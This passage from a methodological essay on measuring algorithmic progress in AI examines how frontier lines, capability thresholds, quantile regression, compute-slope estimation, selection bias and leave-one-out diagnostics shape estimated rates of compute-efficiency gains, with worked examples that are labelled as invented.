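The first model to reach a threshold goes on the frontier however much compute it used, because there is no earlier model to compare it with. A later model that used as much would be left out. The first model is also fairly likely to have reached the threshold by using an enormous amount of compute. This tends to start the fitted line too high and make the estimated rate of progress too fast.

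Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is the first model on Scher's line for a threshold of 45. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. A tenfold fall every week would compound to a factor of 10⁵² in a year. Anthropic presumably already had a more efficient method when Grok 3 came out and released its model slightly later, so the fall doesn't measure a week of algorithmic progress. The same applies to the absurd rate of 5¹² a year from GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4.

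A line through more models softens the effect, but not necessarily by much. If the first model used m powers of ten more compute than it needed to, the log slope rises by

m · (t̄ − t₁) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t₁ is the first model's release date and t̄ is the average date. On Scher's seven-month line for a threshold of 45, a tenfold excess in the first model would multiply the yearly rate by about 19 if the models were evenly spaced. On his much longer line for a threshold of 5, the same excess would multiply it by only 1.8. (His line for 45 is still steep without Grok 3, so this model isn't the only reason for its slope.)

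An older example shows how much a long period reduces the effect of one model's inefficient training. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the data but had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a 30-fold improvement. Over seven years, the two figures differ only slightly as annual rates, at 1.7× and 1.6×. Over a single year, the extra passes would have raised the estimate by almost half.

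One way to reduce this bias is to start the line with the model that used the least compute among those released within, say, three months of the first. That would remove Grok 3 and Grok 4 as starting points in the cases above. The drawbacks are that the window is arbitrary, short lines become shorter, and the choice favours models whose compute is underestimated.

A critic of Scher's method suggests reporting one rate for catching up with developers such as xAI, which are widely thought to have made up for weaker algorithms with more compute, and another for catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. I think this is better in principle than a combined rate, which may describe neither case.

 

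In practice, the second rate is hard to estimate because so many of those companies' models have no reliable compute figure.

### How the threshold changes the answer

Hernandez and Brown's study is also the classic example of choosing a threshold. They retrained existing image classifiers and measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. They could stop counting compute as soon as a model reached that threshold, which isn't possible with published language models because only the total training compute is available.

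Even in this controlled design, the result depended on the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each update to the model during training. At first, many models matched AlexNet's accuracy exactly when the schedule cut the learning rate. With the same architectures, a smoother schedule often reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of two to four, without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

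Hernandez and Brown worried that their rate would depend on the threshold, so they also tried a harder one, the 92.9% accuracy of a later model, ResNet-50. The compute needed to reach that accuracy fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months, compared with every 16 months at AlexNet's level. They were surprised by how close the two rates were.

Epoch AI was less reassured. In its analysis, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress varied by about a factor of ten between easy and hard thresholds. It argues that an easy threshold makes progress look slow because early models can reach it with a moderate increase in compute. With a hard threshold, early models might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so the estimate attributes almost all of the improvement to better algorithms.

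These findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Hernandez and Brown start each line with a model that reached the threshold. Epoch AI uses a fitted equation to predict how much compute older models would have needed for scores they never reached, and it warns that some of these predictions may be outside the range where the equation works. Starting with an observed success is safer, but it leaves out the progress that first made the capability possible. Hernandez and Brown suspect that this missing progress is large. They suggest that scaling up an early game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used.

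Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used the same test but fitted an equation to a broader set of about a hundred image classifiers. They found that compute requirements halved every nine months, which is progress of 2.5× a year. The line fitted to the frontier gives 1.7× a year. The two estimates don't clearly disagree, because the paper's 95% interval for the halving time, 4 to 25 months, corresponds to 1.4× to 8× a year, which includes 1.7×.

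Outside image recognition, Hernandez and Brown's figures depend more on the starting point. In machine translation, the Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier, and 9 times less to match a stronger system from one year earlier. These are yearly rates of about 4× and 9× on the same benchmark. Their most extreme case is a system for the video game Dota 2, which OpenAI retrained with five times less compute after two months. At a yearly rate, that would be more than 15,000×. They caution that this result comes from one research group over a short period, so it shouldn't be compared with progress across a whole field.

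Estimates for language models are sensitive in the same way. In the direct estimates by Ho and colleagues, the capability band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300× a year and the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10×. The bands overlap by two thirds, and the 0.1 shift corresponds to only about two months of progress at the capability frontier. A real change in the rate of algorithmic progress is very unlikely to explain the thirtyfold difference. The shift much more likely added or removed a few important models.

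Low thresholds have another problem when the data contain few early models. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on Scher's index but starts the line for a threshold of 5. Reaching 21.5 takes much more compute than reaching 5, so the line starts too high even if GPT-4 was efficient for its own capability. A good starting model scores only slightly above the threshold.

It therefore makes sense to calculate and plot the slope at many closely spaced thresholds. A slope that changes gradually is more believable than one that jumps when the threshold moves by a point. Agreement between neighbouring thresholds is only weak support, though, since they usually include mostly the same models.

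### Quantile regression as a middle course

Quantile regression offers a compromise between following record-setters and following the average. Instead of the average score at a given level of compute, it estimates a chosen percentile, such as the score that 98% of models don't exceed. It does this with the pinball loss. If r is a model's score minus the fitted value, and τ is the chosen quantile, the loss is

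max(τ · r, (τ − 1) · r)

At τ = 0.98, a model above the curve adds 49 times as much to the loss as one the same distance below it. The total loss is lowest when about 2% of models lie above the curve. Their distance above it doesn't affect the fit, so one extreme result can't pull the curve up to its level.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate the score a developer can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. It combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with about 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. Most of the models are open-weight models that developers made by further training an existing base model. The compute figure is the base model's pre-training compute.

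Their curve has the form

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + βz)))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute. The score rises from y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + L, and β can't be negative, so more compute never lowers the curve. They fitted it with a slightly smoothed pinball loss at τ = 0.98. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

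This simple curve fitted about as well as a more flexible one. Both were meant to have 98% of models below them. In the data used for fitting, the actual share differed from that target by an average of 1.8 percentage points for either curve, compared with 4.1 points for a constant that ignored compute. The curve stayed fairly stable from one period to the next on four of the six benchmarks, but it kept rising in mathematics.

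One model in Zhang and colleagues' data shows why the maximum is a poor guide. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scores 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The next-best models built on the same base score 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a broadly useful improvement, while an isolated spike may come from training on the test questions. On a frontier line, this model would look like a breakthrough. The 98th percentile is also less sensitive to the number of models, since more attempts alone don't keep pushing it up.

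To get a rate of algorithmic progress from such curves, the analyst can fit one for an early period and one for a late period, then find the compute at which each reaches the same score y:

z(y) = [log((y − y₀) / (y₀ + L − y)) − a] / β

The logarithm is natural. The log slope is the difference between the early and late values of z, divided by the years between the periods. The score must be well below both ceilings, because the curve is almost flat near a ceiling and a small error in the score becomes a large error in compute. Above a ceiling, no amount of compute can reach the score. Epoch AI had the same problem with hard thresholds.

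Progress also differs a lot by benchmark. Zhang and colleagues fitted a second equation that uses model size and release date instead of compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 98th-percentile score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Training compute can vary in these comparisons, because developers can train a model of the same size on more data, but the difference between the benchmarks suggests that a single one would be a poor basis for a general rate.

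The main drawback of quantile regression is that it needs more data. If scores at a given level of compute follow a normal distribution, estimating their 98th percentile as precisely as their mean takes about eight times as many models. The 90th percentile takes about three times as many. Only 15 models in Scher's main data score 45 or more, and 2% of 15 is less than one model, so a 98th-percentile curve would depend almost entirely on the record-setting models it was meant to replace.

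Thousands of evaluations can contain less information than the same number of independent ones. More than 600 of the models in the leaderboard data used by Zhang and colleagues are derived from Llama-3-8B and share one compute figure, so an error in that figure would shift all of them together. The 98th percentile also depends on which models people choose to publish. Publishing many poor fine-tuned models would lower it without making any existing method worse.

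Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose which models to test, favouring those that most reduce uncertainty in the curve while covering the whole range of compute. It gave nearly the same curves with about 20% of the evaluation budget, and with 5% on two benchmarks. This saves money on testing, but it can't make up for a lack of models or for compute figures that developers haven't disclosed. Among the smaller set of frontier models, scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but scores on two mathematics benchmarks did not.

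For a data set of about 80 models, a less extreme quantile is more realistic. The analyst could restrict the data to a narrow range of capability and fit the 10th or 20th percentile of log compute against release date. This would estimate how much compute a good developer needs to reach that capability, rather than the least anyone has used. Even then, only a handful of models would fall below the line.

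## Estimating the effect of compute separately from time

A fit to all models has to separate gains due to more compute from gains due to better algorithms. In C = k · log F + b, the compute slope k determines how much of the gain is attributed to compute. Developers increased compute and improved their algorithms over the same years, so k is hard to estimate, and a small error in it can greatly change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

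### Why the data barely separate the two

Suppose that capability at the frontier rises by g units a year while training compute grows G-fold. The extra compute accounts for k · log G of the yearly gain, which leaves Δb = g − k · log G for better algorithms. Putting this into exp(Δb/k) gives

rate = exp(g/k) / G

In an invented set of models, capability rises by exactly 0.6 units and compute grows exactly sixfold each year. The table shows the rate for four values of k.

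| Assumed k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 25× |
| 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 7.1× |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 3.3× |
| 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 2.0× |

All four rows fit the data perfectly. Log compute rises linearly with release date, so either one could explain a given gain equally well. Statisticians call this collinearity.

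Real models don't lie exactly on the compute trend, and only their departures from it contain information about k. Let rᵢ be the difference between a model's log compute and the amount that the trend predicts for its release date. A least-squares regression on both compute and date then gives

k = Σ rᵢCᵢ / Σ rᵢ²

A model with typical compute for its date therefore has almost no effect on k. Small recent models and unusually large early ones have the most leverage, and they tend to be unusual in other ways too. A small recent model may have learned from a larger one, and a large early model may have used compute inefficiently. Each model's share of Σ rᵢ² is worth calculating, because if three models make up most of the total, the regression does little more than compare those three.

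Collinearity also links the errors in the two estimates. If the estimate of k is too low, the estimate of the time trend compensates by being too high. The rate is the time trend divided by k, so both errors raise it. Lowering Ho and colleagues' k by 10% raises their rate from 6× to 7× if the time trend, Δb, stays fixed, and to almost 9× if Δb adjusts as well.

### Comparing models from the same family

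One way to avoid collinearity is to compare models that differ in compute but not in algorithms. Models in the same family usually share a training recipe and are released at about the same time, so differences in their capability should mostly reflect compute. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to each of three Llama families and got slopes of 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. They used the average slope, 0.168, to estimate the rate of about 6× a year (the rounded slopes average 0.167).

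To see how much this depends on one family, the analyst can leave out each in turn and average the other two slopes. The simplest version keeps Δb at 0.297. But Δb also depends on k, because a lower k means attributing more of the capability gain to algorithms. In Ho and colleagues' figures, for example, Δb is 0.26 with the slope from Llama 2 and 0.40 with the slope from Llama 3.1. The difference implies that compute grew about sixfold a year among the frontier models they used, and the analyst can use that rate to estimate roughly how Δb would change with k.

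| Families used | Average k | Rate with Δb fixed | Rate with Δb adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.168 | 5.9× | 5.9× |
| Without Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 4.8× | 3.9× |
| Without the original Llama | 0.16 | 6.4× | 7.0× |
| Without Llama 2 | 0.15 | 7.2× | 9.0× |

Keeping Δb fixed makes the estimate look more robust than it is. The adjusted rates vary by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.5 for the rates calculated with Δb fixed.

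Even the adjusted version understates the problem, because each row still averages two families. Using one family at a time, Ho and colleagues get 5× a year from the original Llama, 4× from Llama 2 and 20× from Llama 3.1, with a 95% interval of 7× to 50× for the last. These intervals reflect uncertainty in how b changes over time but treat each family's k as known, although each k comes from only four models. Treating the three families as a random sample would give a 95% interval for the average k of about 0.06 to 0.27, which corresponds to between 1.5× and about 2,000× a year. The upper end is implausible, but the width of the range shows that three families are too few to estimate the average k precisely.

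The estimate also depends on the order of averaging. Averaging the slopes and then calculating a rate gives 6×, while calculating the three rates separately and taking their geometric mean gives 7.4×.

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope. They don't know why it is so low, and as far as they know, the smaller models in that family were not distilled. They kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. They were right to, since an unexpectedly high rate is not a good reason to exclude a family. A fourth family, Qwen 2.5, has a slope of 0.15 in their run with distilled models, so Llama 3.1 is less of an outlier than it seems when compared only with the other Llama families.

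Whitfill and colleagues based their time-horizon estimate on these same two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They chose these families because each comes in several sizes and, in their view, varies little in distillation or data quality. They regressed the log of the time horizon on log compute, with one shared slope and a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. The straight line fitted reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

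But Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 had the two lowest slopes in Ho and colleagues' work. Those slopes are for capability score rather than time horizon, but the two measures are closely related. In Ho and colleagues' data, a linear fit of log time horizon on capability score had an R² of 0.85. If the older Llama families would also have steeper slopes on time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues' choice of families makes their estimated rate of algorithmic progress too high.

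Whitfill and colleagues also noticed that a model family can differ from the wider field in how it divides extra compute between parameters and training data. Developers across the field have probably kept the ratio of data to parameters closer to constant than it is within these families. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss (prediction error) with the best split between data and parameters. An analyst who uses families to estimate k should also check for this difference, because adding only parameters can bring different returns from adding both parameters and data.

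### One slope for all models

Using only families leaves very few models, so Ho and colleagues also estimated k from every model with a compute figure, plotting capability against log compute and ignoring release dates. This gave k = 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24. They used this slope to calculate their rates of 2.7× and 3.5× a year for the two frontiers.

Their ordinary least-squares regression also used models from across the data, but it included release date:

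C = k · log F + b · t

Here t is the number of years since the earliest model, and b is the yearly gain in capability with compute held constant. The estimate of b was 0.37 and the rate was 20× a year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. These figures imply a compute slope of about 0.12, a little over half the pooled value.

The two slopes differ because larger models also tend to be newer. When the regression leaves out the date, k includes some of the benefit of better algorithms. In general,

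pooled k = k + b · d

where d is how many years later, on average, a model with one more unit of log compute came out. With the figures above, d would be about 0.27, which means that a model with ten times more compute tended to come out about seven months later.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the pooled slope too high, and that 2.7× and 3.5× are therefore probably too low. All three Llama families have slopes below 0.22, which supports this. The narrow interval around the pooled slope is misleading because it measures only random error, and the main problem is bias.

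Including the date removes this bias but brings collinearity back. Ho and colleagues say that it is hard to tell from the regression whether gains come from compute or algorithms, so they use it only as a rough check on their main result. They find loose agreement, with central estimates from 2.7× to 20×, and most of that spread comes from how they treat k.

### The 2024 estimate

The older estimate of 3× a year also came from a regression with both compute and time. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 400 evaluations from around 200 papers and ran 25 models themselves. The evaluations used three standard collections of text, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. About 231 models had all the necessary information. The main analysis included at most three models from each paper, to stop a few papers from dominating, and this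 removed about 50 of these models.

The equation relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters N, the size of its training data D and the years t since a reference date:

L = (A / N^α) · exp(−α_year · t) + (B / D^β) · exp(−β_year · t)

Loss falls with more parameters, more data and the passage of time, which stands for algorithmic progress. The yearly progress is β_year/β in using data and α_year/α in using parameters, and their sum is the rate for compute, in natural logs. Both ratios divide by the effect of scale, so the rate is fragile for the same reason as in the newer work.

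Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared about 90 specifications using leave-one-out cross-validation. For each specification, they left out one AI model, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing model's loss, then repeated this for every model. A leave-one-out test of a slope also drops one model at a time, but it measures how far the slope moves instead of the prediction error.

The researchers chose a specification with a mean squared error of 0.048 over the one with the lowest error, 0.042. They judged the difference to be small, and the specification they chose had two fewer parameters and gave a single rate of progress instead of one per benchmark.

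Its predictions were accurate, with an R² of about 0.91 on held-out models. But this accuracy is weak evidence about the rate of algorithmic progress. When compute and date rise together, an equation can make accurate predictions for new models even if it attributes far too much of the improvement to either compute or date. In the invented example above, all four values of k would have given zero error in cross-validation.

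The preferred specification gave a halving time of 6.1 months, or 3.9× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Combining the estimates from all the specifications gave 7.5 months, or 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The second interval is wider partly because its confidence level is higher, but the choice of specification clearly adds a lot of uncertainty.

The published interval also changed between versions. The first version by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The version published at the NeurIPS conference kept the 8 months but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That interval corresponds to yearly factors of 64× to 1.5×, the range that Epoch AI now lists for the study, although it calls this a 95% interval. Anson Ho reports that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the study's code,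 which didn't change the numbers much.

A simpler method in the paper's appendix gave lower estimates of progress. The compute requirement halved every 11.7 months among models with about the same loss as Megatron-LM (2.0× progress a year), and every 16.6 months among models with about the same loss as ALiBi (1.7× a year). Both rates fall within the wide interval, so they neither contradict the main estimate nor give it much support.

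Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that algorithmic improvements and larger scale had historically arrived together, and that this collinearity makes their contributions hard to separate. Epoch AI repeated the warning under the main chart in its summary of the study. Anson Ho later added that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gains from data efficiency to parameter efficiency, while the total stayed more stable. The estimate of total progress is therefore more credible than the split between data and parameter efficiency, though it could still be biased.

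### When developers choose compute to suit their algorithms

The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that this is hard to believe and shows how it can distort the estimated rate of progress. Developers test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on the final training run. If the quality of their algorithms affects that decision, a regression will not correctly separate the effect of scale from the effect of quality.

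Whitfill works this out for the size of the training data, leaving aside the effects of model size and of the minimum loss that no model can get below. Four quantities determine the bias:

- p is the true yearly progress in using data, in natural logs.
- g is the yearly growth of log dataset size.
- c is the covariance between log dataset size and how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of the trend.
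- v is the residual variance of log dataset size, meaning the variance left after removing its trend over time.

In a large sample, the error in the estimated rate is

bias = −(p + g) · c / (v + c)

The bias has the opposite sign to c, provided that c is greater than −v. The regression underestimates progress if developers with better algorithms also use more data (c is positive) and overestimates it if they use less (c is negative).

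The residual variance v is in the denominator, so collinearity increases the bias as well as the noise in the estimate. Suppose p is 0.45, g is 1 and c is −0.1. With v = 1, the regression gives 0.61. With v = 0.25, it gives 1.42, more than three times the true value of 0.45. If c is +0.1 instead, the estimates are 0.32 and 0.04. More data of the same kind won't remove the bias. Leaving out one model at a time won't reveal it either, because it comes from a pattern across many models.

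The sign of c isn't obvious. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since both depend on strong engineering. But a company with better algorithms may need less data to release a leading model. For example, if Anthropic could beat xAI with a modest dataset, it would have little reason to collect a massive one.

Whitfill also ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set true progress at 45% a year, gave developers random differences in quality, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each level of correlation between quality and log dataset size. At a correlation of 0.5, the regression gave 16.5% a year, and at −0.5 it gave 93%. He warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, because they depend on how much quality varies between developers, which he had to assume.

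Errors in compute estimates cause a similar bias, making k too low and the rate of progress too high. A model whose compute is overestimated seems to have used its compute inefficiently, so recorded compute and apparent quality have a negative covariance. For example, if true progress is 3.2× a year, compute grows 4× a year, and true compute varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, then errors typical of Epoch AI's "Confident" grade would lead a regression on all models to estimate progress at about 4× a year. With errors typical of the "Likely" grade, the estimate would be almost 8×.

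Whitfill compares the 2024 study's estimate of β, around 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 from experiments in which researchers trained models with the same algorithms on different amounts of data. Since β is in the denominator of the rate of progress, he suggests as a first pass that the study overstated progress by a factor of about nine. If the natural log of the total rate were divided by nine, the study's estimate of 3× a year would fall to 1.1×.

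Selection bias is unlikely to explain all of that gap. Any split between data and algorithms must reproduce the same yearly fall in loss, so in Whitfill's simplified model the true β(p + g) must equal the estimated one. He says the study's rate is roughly double the 0.45 in his simulation, or about 0.9. With β = 0.37, true progress would then be positive only if datasets had grown by less than about 12% a year, and they almost certainly grew faster.

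A difference in the equations probably explains part of the gap. The experiments measure how quickly the loss approaches a minimum that no model can get below. The study's preferred equation has no such minimum, which makes its exponent smaller. Whitfill notes that the two results could differ for many reasons, and that the 2024 study attributed the gap to the scale of its models.

Anson Ho called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and agreed that quality clearly differs across developers. He still thinks the evidence favours progress of several times a year, partly because different methods support that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on the knowledge test MMLU. He gets 2–5× a year from this comparison, using the relationship between pre-training compute and scores among non-reasoning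 GPT models. The compute slope is a problem here too, because later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute. That should make the slope too steep and his rate too low.

A regression can remove some of the bias by giving each developer its own constant. Mertens and colleagues included constants for ten major developers, three groups of smaller ones, and three time periods. Their outcome was the log-odds of a model's MMLU-Pro score, log(y / (1 − y)), where y is the score as a fraction. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79.

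The results confirm that developers differ in efficiency. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. Developers of larger models seemed somewhat less efficient, but this relationship was not statistically significant. If it is real, c would be negative, and studies that ignore these differences would overestimate progress.

Developer constants can't remove differences between models from the same company. After accounting for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. If a company uses its best recipes for its largest training runs, the bias remains. Estimating shared progress also still involves dividing by the compute effect. If the true compute effect were 0.63 instead of 0.79 and the period effect stayed the same, shared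 progress would be about 12× over the period instead of 7.5×.

Whitfill suggests two better solutions. One is to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. The other is to find what economists call an instrument, which here means something that changed how much compute developers used without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A sudden chip shortage that hit only some developers might qualify, but only if they didn't respond by working harder on efficiency.

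### Gains that grow with scale

Everything so far assumes that k stays the same as algorithms improve. But a new algorithm could also make k larger, as the Transformer seems to have done. The current version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures this by fitting

L − 1.9 = A · F^(−a)

where 1.9 is the estimated minimum loss and a larger exponent a means that extra compute helps more. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. With these exponents, the Transformer's advantage more than doubles for each tenfold increase in its compute.

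Most other changes had no such effect. A Transformer with four later improvements removed had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. The only other important scale-dependent gain in the analysis came from a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling.

In an extrapolation to a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, the better balance by 3.7 and the remaining innovations by 2.6. Together, these give a gain of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012, compared with the 22,000× implied by the 2024 study's central rate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20×.

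These totals are very sensitive to the exponents. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, or about 1.8× to 2.6× a year. The LSTM might also scale better with more careful tuning at each size. Anson Ho adds that the scale dependence could change at larger scales.

The apparent rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm the analyst uses for comparison. If developers train the same modern Transformer with 4.1 times more compute each year, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Analysts should therefore state which older algorithm they used and the range of compute their estimate covers.

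Scale dependence can also make correct measurements look like outliers. Suppose that an old algorithm has k = 0.15, a new one has k = 0.18, and they perform equally well at 10²¹ FLOP. At 10²³ FLOP the new algorithm is ahead by 0.14 units of capability, and at 10²⁵ FLOP by 0.28, which is about a year of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate. The largest new models will lie far above a single line fitted with the old slope. They will seem to have too much influence, and removing them will improve the fit, but the error may be in the equation rather than the data.

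The analyst can tell the difference by plotting each model's distance from the fitted line against its compute, separately for older and newer models. If large new models from several developers lie above the line, and the distance grows steadily with compute, a change in k is a plausible explanation. If only one of them lies above the line, an error in its score or compute is more likely.

The equation can also include a term that lets k change over time, but estimating it requires old and new models at both small and large scales. Ho and colleagues say they don't have enough such data. In the 2024 study, three specifications with other kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred one, so even 231 models were too few to show whether the gains grew with scale.

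## Leaving out one model at a time

The simplest way to find out whether an estimated rate depends on one AI model is to remove that model and estimate the rate again. Leave-one-out analysis does this for each model in turn. It needs no extra data and little computing time, but the analyst has to repeat the whole estimate each time, including identifying which models are on the frontier.

### The procedure

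For a single capability threshold, the procedure has six steps:

1. Build the efficiency frontier from all the models, fit the line and record its log slope as the baseline.
2. Remove one frontier model from the full data set.
3. Rebuild the frontier from the models that remain.
4. Refit the line. Record the new slope, the number of models on the line, and the first and last release dates.
5. Put the model back and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next frontier model.
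6. Report the lowest and highest slopes, the model whose removal gave each, and the removal that changed the slope most.

When a line is fit only to frontier models, removing any other model doesn't change it, so only the frontier models need testing. Scher's line for a threshold of 5 is based on 80 models, but testing it takes only seven refits because only seven of them are on the frontier. Testing a line fit to all models takes one refit per model.

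Step 3 is easy to skip. Scher warns against deleting a point from the line and refitting the rest, because other models may join the frontier once that model is removed.

If the final estimate combines several thresholds, the analyst should also remove each model in turn from all the lines at once and recalculate the combined rate. A model that starts three lines can affect the combined rate much more than it affects any one of them.

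Leaving out a model takes more care with the equation C = k · log F + b. Removing a model from the capability frontier can change which later models count as record-setters. It can also change the scores, because Ho and colleagues estimate all the capability scores together from a shared set of benchmark results. A strict test would therefore re-estimate the scores after each removal. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index wouldn't change, because each is an average of one model's own results. The analyst should also recalculate the rate each time, since a removal can change both k and the yearly gain in b. An analyst can test k in the same way by leaving out whole model families.

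### A worked example

Suppose five invented models make up the frontier for some threshold. They came out at years 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the base-10 logarithms of their training compute are 25.6, 24.7, 24.5, 24.2 and 24.0. The fitted line falls by 1.48 a year, which means that training compute falls by a factor of 30 a year. For now, assume that no other model can join the frontier.

| Model removed | Log slope without it | Factor per year |
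|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 | 30× |
| Year 0 | 0.96 | 9× |
| Year 0.25 | 1.63 | 43× |
| Year 0.5 | 1.48 | 30× |
| Year 0.75 | 1.46 | 29× |
| Year 1 | 1.76 | 57× |

The first model has the most influence. Removing it cuts the estimated rate by more than two thirds, while removing the last model almost doubles the rate. Removing the middle model doesn't change the rate, because its release date is exactly the average.

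An analyst could report this as "30× a year, with a leave-one-out range of 9× (without the first model) to 57× (without the last)". Giving the number of models instead of this range would hide how much the estimate depends on the first and last models.

### Leverage, DFBETA and Cook's distance

Statisticians have formulas that give the same information from a single fit. They use two quantities for each model. One is its residual eᵢ, the difference between its actual log compute and the value on the fitted line. The other is its leverage, which for a straight line is

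hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

where n is the number of models on the line, tᵢ is the model's release date and t̄ is the average date. Leverage depends only on dates. It is never more than 1, and the values for all the models on a line add up to 2.

DFBETA is the change in an estimated coefficient due to one observation. For the log slope s, with s₍ᵢ₎ as the slope after removing model i, it is

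DFBETAᵢ = s − s₍ᵢ₎ = −(tᵢ − t̄) · eᵢ / [(1 − hᵢ) · Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²]

A positive value means that the model makes the estimated rate faster. If either tᵢ − t̄ or eᵢ is zero, so is DFBETA.

Cook's distance measures how much all the fitted values move when a model drops out. For a line with two coefficients, it is

Dᵢ = [eᵢ² / (2 · MSE)] · [hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)²]

where MSE is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2. Penn State's *Influential Points*, a chapter of an online statistics course, suggests investigating a point if this distance is above 0.5 and treating it as probably influential above 1.

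These are the values for the invented models:

| Model | Residual | Leverage | DFBETA | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 2.22 |
| Year 0.25 | −0.27 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.39 |
| Year 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Year 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Year 1 | 0.14 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 0.64 |

The first and last models have equal leverage, but the first is nearly twice as far from the line, so removing it changes the slope nearly twice as much. The second model is slightly further from the line than the first, but removing it changes the slope less than a third as much because its date is closer to the average.

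DFBETA is more useful here because the slope determines the rate, and Cook's distance also counts changes in the height of the line. In a Penn State teaching example with 21 points, the most extreme point follows the trend fairly well. Removing it changes the slope only from 4.93 to 5.12, but its Cook's distance is 0.70, high enough to justify a closer look.

The usual cut-offs are of little use for lines fitted to so few models. Penn State describes a common rule that flags any point with more than three times the average leverage. With five models, the average is 0.4 and the cut-off is 1.2, which no point can reach. *Diagnostics for Leverage and Influence*, a set of university lecture slides by Chen, gives a cut-off of 2/√n, or 0.894 for five models, for a scaled version of DFBETA. This version divides the change in slope by its standard error, estimated without the omitted model. The last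 invented model scores 0.896 and the first scores 13. The first model's score is so high mainly because the other four happen to lie almost exactly on a line, which makes the estimated error tiny.

Martin and Roberts (2010) propose setting cut-offs by resampling the data, and in their simulations this seemed to work well in small samples. But a frontier line rarely has more than eight models, so the analyst can instead publish every leave-one-out slope so that readers can see which removals matter.

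### When removing a model lets another one in

We now add to the example a sixth model that came out at year 0.05 with a log compute of 25.7. It used slightly more compute than the first model, so it isn't on the frontier and the baseline slope is still 1.48.

If the analyst removes the first model and rebuilds the frontier, the hidden model takes the first model's place and the estimate rises slightly, to 39× a year (a slope of 1.60). Without rebuilding, the estimate would fall by more than two thirds, to 9× a year (a slope of 0.96).

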